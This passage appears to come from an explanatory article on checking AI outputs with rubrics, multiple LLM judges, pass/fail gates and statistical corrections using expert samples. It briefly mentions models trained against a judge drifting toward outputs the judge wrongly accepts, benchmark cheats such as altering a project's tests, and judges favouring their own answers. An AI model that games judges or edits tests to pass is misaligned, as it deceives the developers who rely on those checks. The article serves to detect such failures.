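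The failure rates also depend heavily on which model decides whether an answer broke the rules. For 45 rubrics, Qin and colleagues changed only that model and kept the misleading answers and all the scores the same. The failure rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 made this decision for the main results, so the range of 8% to 26% may be too low. The researchers found mistakes in some of their reference material, so they don't claim to know which of the three models was most accurate.

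Rubrics written by the same model can also differ from one attempt to the next. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard tasks, and on 27 of them some rubrics failed and others didn't. A developer therefore needs to test the specific rubrics it will use in training, because a good result for one rubric is weak evidence about the next.

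## How can partial checks be combined?

Any single test, rubric or judge lets some bad work through, so developers usually apply several and accept an output only if it passes them all. How much this helps depends on whether the checks are wrong about different outputs, and on how many faults none of them covers.

### What does passing several checks show?

Suppose 60% of a model's research reports are good, and a check passes 98% of the good ones and 50% of the bad ones. Of 1,000 reports, it passes 588 good ones and 200 bad ones, so about 75% of the reports that pass are good.

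Now suppose a developer adds two more checks with the same error rates. If the checks err independently, a bad report that gets past one is no more likely than any other bad report to get past the next. About 565 good reports and 50 bad ones then pass all three, so 92% of those that pass are good. In general,

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{passes all } k \text{ checks}) = \frac{g\,a^k}{g\,a^k + (1-g)\,b^k}$$

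where $g$ is the share of outputs that are good, and $a$ and $b$ are the shares of good and bad outputs that each check passes. If the three checks instead flag exactly the same reports, the second and third change nothing and the share stays at 75%.

There may also be faults that no check examines. Suppose 30% of the bad reports are bad only in such ways, for example because they leave out an important trial that is on nobody's list. The checks can't tell these reports from good ones, so they too pass each check 98% of the time. However many checks the developer adds, the share of good reports among those that pass can't exceed

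$$\frac{g}{g + (1-g)\,u} = \frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.3} \approx 83\%$$

where $u$ is the share of bad outputs whose faults all go unexamined. In the table below, each check still passes half of all bad reports, so it passes about 29% of those with faults it can detect.

| Number of checks | Good reports that pass them all | Share good among passing reports, if checks err independently | The same, if 30% of bad reports have only unexamined faults |
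|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 96% | 85% | 81% |
| 3 | 94% | 92% | 82% |
| 5 | 90% | 98% | 83% |
| 10 | 82% | 99.9% | 83% |

In the last column, the checks after the third add about one percentage point in total, while the developer discards more and more good reports. A check for a new kind of fault would help more. If it exposed a third of the hidden cases, the ceiling would rise to 88%. These percentages are invented, and in practice nobody knows $u$ in advance. But a developer can have experts read a random sample of the reports that pass to estimate what share are good.

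### Judges that make the same mistakes

Real checks fall somewhere between full independence and complete overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models choose the better of two answers on pairs with a trusted verdict, then measured how strongly the judges' errors correlated. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, they carry about as much information as

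$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. In the main experiment, five small models with two kinds of prompt made ten judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5.

Stronger judges made fewer mistakes but shared more of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one dataset, but their errors correlated at 0.56. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If the three checks in the first example shared their errors to that degree, about 81% of the reports passing all three would be good, instead of 92%. (This uses the beta-binomial distribution, a common model for correlated events.)

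The effective number of judges doesn't measure accuracy. Adding small models to a panel of strong ones raised this number, because the two groups made different mistakes. But on one dataset, the three strong judges' majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven. On a second dataset, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

Agreement among judges can look more convincing than it is. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families decided how pairs of sentences were logically related. Together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and 29 of those answers (9%) differed from the majority answer of 100 people. Nine independent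 judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. The 9% error rate may be high for ordinary material, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs that people disagree about.

Checks that work in different ways probably share fewer failures than several judges reading the same text. For example, there is little reason to expect a database lookup to fail on the same reports as a model reading for sense.

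### Weighted sums and gates

Requiring an output to pass every check treats all failures alike. A rubric usually adds up points, so strengths can make up for a failure. Suppose a rubric for research reports has ten equally weighted criteria. A report that cites a nonexistent source but meets the other nine criteria scores 90%. An honest report that misses two requested topics scores 80%, even though most readers would prefer it.

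A gate reverses the ranking because it rejects the first report for its invented source, whatever the report's other merits. Giving real sources more weight could also reverse the ranking, but it makes the scores hard to interpret. If real sources counted for 10 points and each other criterion for 1, the first report would score 47%, but a report with real sources and nothing else right would score 53%. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) similarly notes that vetoes and strict priorities need a different specification from a weighted sum.

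Developers can also combine the two. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, present a benchmark of 100 software tasks with the scoring rule

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any gate fails} \\ \min\left(\sum_i w_i c_i,\ \kappa\right) & \text{if a blocker fails} \\ \sum_i w_i c_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $c_i$ is the score on criterion $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. A blocker is a criterion whose failure caps the total at $\kappa$, for example at 0.60. With that cap, the report with the invented source would score 60% and still lose to the honest one. The benchmark uses gates in only 14 tasks, for conditions such as leaving the project's own tests untouched.

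Partial credit shows differences between models that an all-or-nothing score would hide. Four of the seven models that Vrdoljak and colleagues tested earned full marks on 1% to 4% of their attempts. With partial credit, the same four scored between 32% and 40%, and one was clearly ahead of the other three.

Gates are especially useful when a dangerous output can closely resemble a good one. In one task from *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, the agent writes instructions for a machine tool. If a simulation shows the tool colliding with something or gouging the material, the score is 0, however close the finished shape is to the target.

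A failed check can rule out an answer only if it overrides the final score. *OG-Rank* (2025), which trains a model to rank options, scores each answer from −3 to 3 on five rubrics, including one for safety. A catastrophic safety failure sets the safety score to −3, but the total is still a weighted sum of all five. With equal weights, an answer that failed this way but was perfect on the other four would average 1.8, higher than a harmless answer that scored 1 on everything.

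### When is a gate too strict?

A gate rejects any work that fails its check, even when the check is wrong. Suppose each literature review cites 50 works, and the lookup wrongly reports 1% of real works as missing. A review that cites only real works then has a 61% chance of passing ($0.99^{50}$). If 2% of reviews contain an invented source, the gate will correctly reject 20 reviews in every 1,000 and wrongly reject about 387.

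A second lookup that cleared 95% of the false alarms would reduce the wrongly rejected reviews to about 24. That is still more than the 20 reviews with invented sources, so a person should check the citations that are still flagged before anyone discards a review. If nobody can confirm the failures, lowering or capping a review's score is safer than giving it a zero.

Before using a gate, developers can look for such problems by running it on work whose quality they already know. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, a task is ready only if its author's solution gets full marks and both an unchanged project and one with only a new comment get 0. Many tasks also include other valid solutions, which must pass, and deliberate cheats, which must fail. For literature reviews, developers might use a sound review that cites obscure foreign journals and a polished one with a single invented trial. Preparing these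 examples takes expert time, and they test only for mistakes that somebody thought of.

### Do better weights help?

Even without a gate, equal weights can rank a wrong answer above a correct one. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, give the example of a rubric under which a wrong answer about the capital of France scores higher than "Paris" because it has a heading and a friendly closing. They have a language model compare the criteria two at a time, then calculate weights from its choices. The model compares each pair in both orders, so ten criteria need 90 comparisons per round, but the resulting weights can be reused for every answer to the same request. They report that this method consistently beat equal weights on six benchmarks.

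*From Structure to Validity* (2026), however, found no consistent improvement from changing only how the scores were weighted and combined, while keeping the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed. Its alternative weights came from a different method, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. I expect weights to matter most when a rubric mixes essential and trivial criteria, but then deleting the trivial ones may work just as well.

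### Correcting a judge with an expert sample

Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 reports. Experts then grade a random 200 of them, with these results.

| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 126 | 30 | 156 |
| Judge fails | 6 | 38 | 44 |
| Total | 132 | 68 | 200 |

On these 200 reports, the judge passes 78% and the experts pass 66%, so the judge is too generous by 12 percentage points. Subtracting 12 from 80 gives a corrected estimate of 68%. This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, which combines many cheap predictions with a few trusted labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes it as

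$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j)$$

where $\hat p$ is the judge's overall pass rate, $m$ is the number of outputs that experts graded, and $\hat Y_j$ and $Y_j$ are the judge's and the experts' verdicts on output $j$ (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail).

An older correction uses the judge's sensitivity $q_1$, the share of good outputs that it passes, and its specificity $q_0$, the share of bad outputs that it fails. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this version:

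$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here $q_1$ is 126/132, or 0.955, and $q_0$ is 38/68, or 0.559, so the estimate is about 70%. The two corrections differ because the judge passed 80% of all the reports but only 78% of the sample. The first correction treats that 2-point difference as a 2-point increase in the share of good reports. The second allows for the judge's errors. Replacing a bad report with a good one adds only 0.51 passes on average, so a 2-point increase in the pass rate implies an increase of about 4 points in the share of good reports.

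A refinement called PPI++ scales this adjustment. It adds $\lambda$ times the 2 points to the experts' 66%, and sets $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible. The table gives approximate 95% margins of error for all the methods.

| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 80% | ±0.8 points, but biased |
| Experts alone | 66% | ±6.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 68% | ±5.7 points |
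| PPI++ ($\lambda \approx 0.67$) | 67% | ±5.3 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 70% | ±8.6 points |

The uncorrected figure looks the most precise but is the furthest from the experts' figure. The judge's 10,000 verdicts also add less information than readers might expect. With PPI++, they make 200 expert grades about as informative as 305 would be without the judge. Correcting for the judge's sensitivity and specificity gives a less precise estimate here than using the expert grades alone.

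That isn't unusual. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs must be right at least 85% of the time before this correction can beat expert grades alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, met that standard, though one was good enough on an easier benchmark. In one of their examples, about 200 expert labels bring the interval's total width below 10 points, but the corrected accuracy is close to zero, where the interval gets cut off. Their intervals on Chatbot Arena were 18 to 27 points wide.

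The older correction has an advantage when the expert sample comes from a different batch. If the new batch contains more good outputs, the judge's sensitivity and specificity can stay the same while the gap between its pass rate and the experts' pass rate changes. That change would bias prediction-powered inference but not the older correction.

### High agreement doesn't replace correction

Researchers often report that a judge agrees well with people and then analyse its scores as if people had given them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports simulations in which this produced false findings. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect", probably because a judge with little random error can make even a small bias towards one system look statistically significant.

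Arawjo's software does not apply a correction with fewer than 15 expert labels. He also suggests a rule of thumb based on the squared correlation between the judge's scores and people's. The judge is worth using alongside the expert labels if this is 0.4 or above, and is too poor to use if it is below 0.2. In the example above, the squared correlation is 0.34.

Counting every judge's vote as separate evidence causes a similar problem. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 answer pairs, each with votes from ten judges. In up to 28% of these sets, treating the 1,000 votes as independent produced a statistically significant difference that disappeared when they treated each pair as one observation.

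### When does a correction stop working?

A correction measured on one model may not suit another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with an answer key. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but an LLM judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with the same sensitivity and specificity for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a margin of error that excluded zero. The shared correction failed because the judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen.

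With separate expert labels for each model, PPI++ put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval still just missed the true difference. Fiedler therefore recommends first checking the judge's error rates for each model, and making a weaker claim if those rates are high or differ greatly between models. Checking two models separately doubles the labelling.

A judge's specificity, the share of bad outputs it catches, can change when the mix of outputs changes, even if they all come from one model. Suppose a judge catches 90% of bad short reports but only 50% of bad long ones. In an expert sample with equal numbers of each, its specificity is 70%. If 80% of the bad reports in the next batch are long, its specificity falls to 58%, although the judge hasn't changed. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives the general result and shows that asking the judge several times doesn't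 reliably fix the problem. Taking the majority of three independent calls raises an accuracy of 90% to 97%, but lowers one of 40% to 35%.

Training against the judge makes this kind of change likely, because it rewards work that the judge wrongly accepts. Suppose training raises the pass rate in the earlier example from 80% to 95%, while experts would still pass only 66%. Subtracting the old 12 points gives an estimated expert pass rate of 83%, and correcting with the old sensitivity and specificity gives 99%. Both estimates are too high because the judge now accepts about 94% of bad reports, up from 44% when the experts measured it.

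The ordinary medical run in Yang and colleagues' rubric-dropout experiments showed this problem. The training judge's scores exceeded the stronger judge's by 29 points at one stage and by up to 44 later. Subtracting 29 throughout would have overrated the later model by as much as 15 points. The researchers point out that a constant bias can't explain why one judge's scores fell while the other's rose. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weaker judge, an error rate measured at the start would also have soon become outdated.

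Developers therefore need experts to grade new outputs from the model they intend to release. They also need new expert grades if they generate many reports and keep only those the judge scores highest, because this too favors reports that the judge overrates.

### A working procedure

A developer checking literature reviews could start with pass/fail checks that take almost no effort to run, such as whether the links work and the cited titles exist. Most of the effort goes into building and testing these checks. Running them first avoids the work of judging reviews that would fail anyway, as long as someone confirms the doubtful failures.

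The next check is a rubric, which tests for specific content and shows what needs fixing. Someone has to write criteria for each question, and checking ten criteria separately on 1,000 reviews takes 10,000 calls to the judge. Checking the whole rubric in one call per review takes only 1,000 and, in the RAND comparison of grading methods, was usually more accurate when the judge was a strong model.

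A holistic comparison can then catch faults that the rubric leaves out. Without seeing the rubric, the judge compares each review with another in both orders, which takes two calls. If experts have already accepted the other review, a win is also some evidence that the new one is good enough to use. The rubric and the holistic verdict can differ sharply, as they did in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical test.

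If the developer is also training the model, they should keep some checks out of the reward. A stronger judge is expensive, but it needs to grade only occasional samples, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments. A different judge with the same rubric can reveal the training judge's mistakes, but not what the rubric omits, so some criteria need to stay out of training too. The judge shouldn't be the model under test, because, as *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) warns, a model's preference for its own answers can invalidate a correction. If the developer keeps choosing between versions by their scores on a held-out check, that check gradually becomes another target and needs replacing.

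Experts should read the cases where the checks disagree and a random sample of the rest. An expert who saw only disagreements would have missed Kohli's 29 unanimous errors. Suppose the rubric and the holistic comparison disagree on 100 of 1,000 reviews. Experts read all 100 and find 50 bad ones, then read a random 100 of the other 900 and find 9. Scaling up the 9 gives about 81 bad reviews among the 900, for an estimated total of 131, or 13%. Pooling the 200 reviews without weighting them would give 30%.

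This calculation works because the developer fixed the sampling rule beforehand. If the experts' early verdicts determine which reviews they read next, the ordinary formulas may no longer apply. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most prediction-powered methods assume a fixed sampling rule, although newer ones allow adaptive sampling.

Expert reading takes the most time. At an hour per review, roughly what each comparison in GDPval took, 200 reviews would occupy one person for five working weeks. Difficult cases may need a second expert, and perhaps a discussion between the two. But the developer can use the same grades to correct the judge, see which judges share mistakes, and find recurring faults to turn into new checks.

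### How to report the results

If a report gives only a total score, readers can't see which checks an output failed or replace the developer's weights with their own. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports the three parts of its score separately, so that readers can reweight them without repeating the tests. Fiedler's checklist for judge results includes the type of correction, the number of expert labels and whether they came from the same model, the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and an interval that covers uncertainty in both the expert sample and the test set. Reporting all of this takes a few extra lines once the work is done, but Arawjo cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics.

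The wording should say what each check tested. "All the cited titles exist" is a claim that a lookup can support, while "the citations are accurate" isn't. For the earlier example, a developer might write:

> All 10,000 reviews passed our checks for working links and real titles. A language-model judge passed 80% of them. Experts graded a random sample of 200 and passed 66%, while the judge passed 78% of the same sample. After correcting for this difference, we estimate that 68% of all the reviews are acceptable (95% interval: 62% to 74%). We did not check whether the reviews omit relevant trials or whether the cited studies are fraudulent.

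The last sentence takes no extra work and may be the most useful one to a pharmacist, who can then search for missing trials before relying on a review. A developer can list only the omissions it knows about, so it helps to ask the experts what they didn't examine.

Even a fault that the experts looked for can be present when they find no examples. If none of 200 randomly chosen reviews contains a dangerous dose, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence level, or 150 in 10,000 reviews. "We found none in 200" is therefore a better description than "the reviews contain no dangerous doses".
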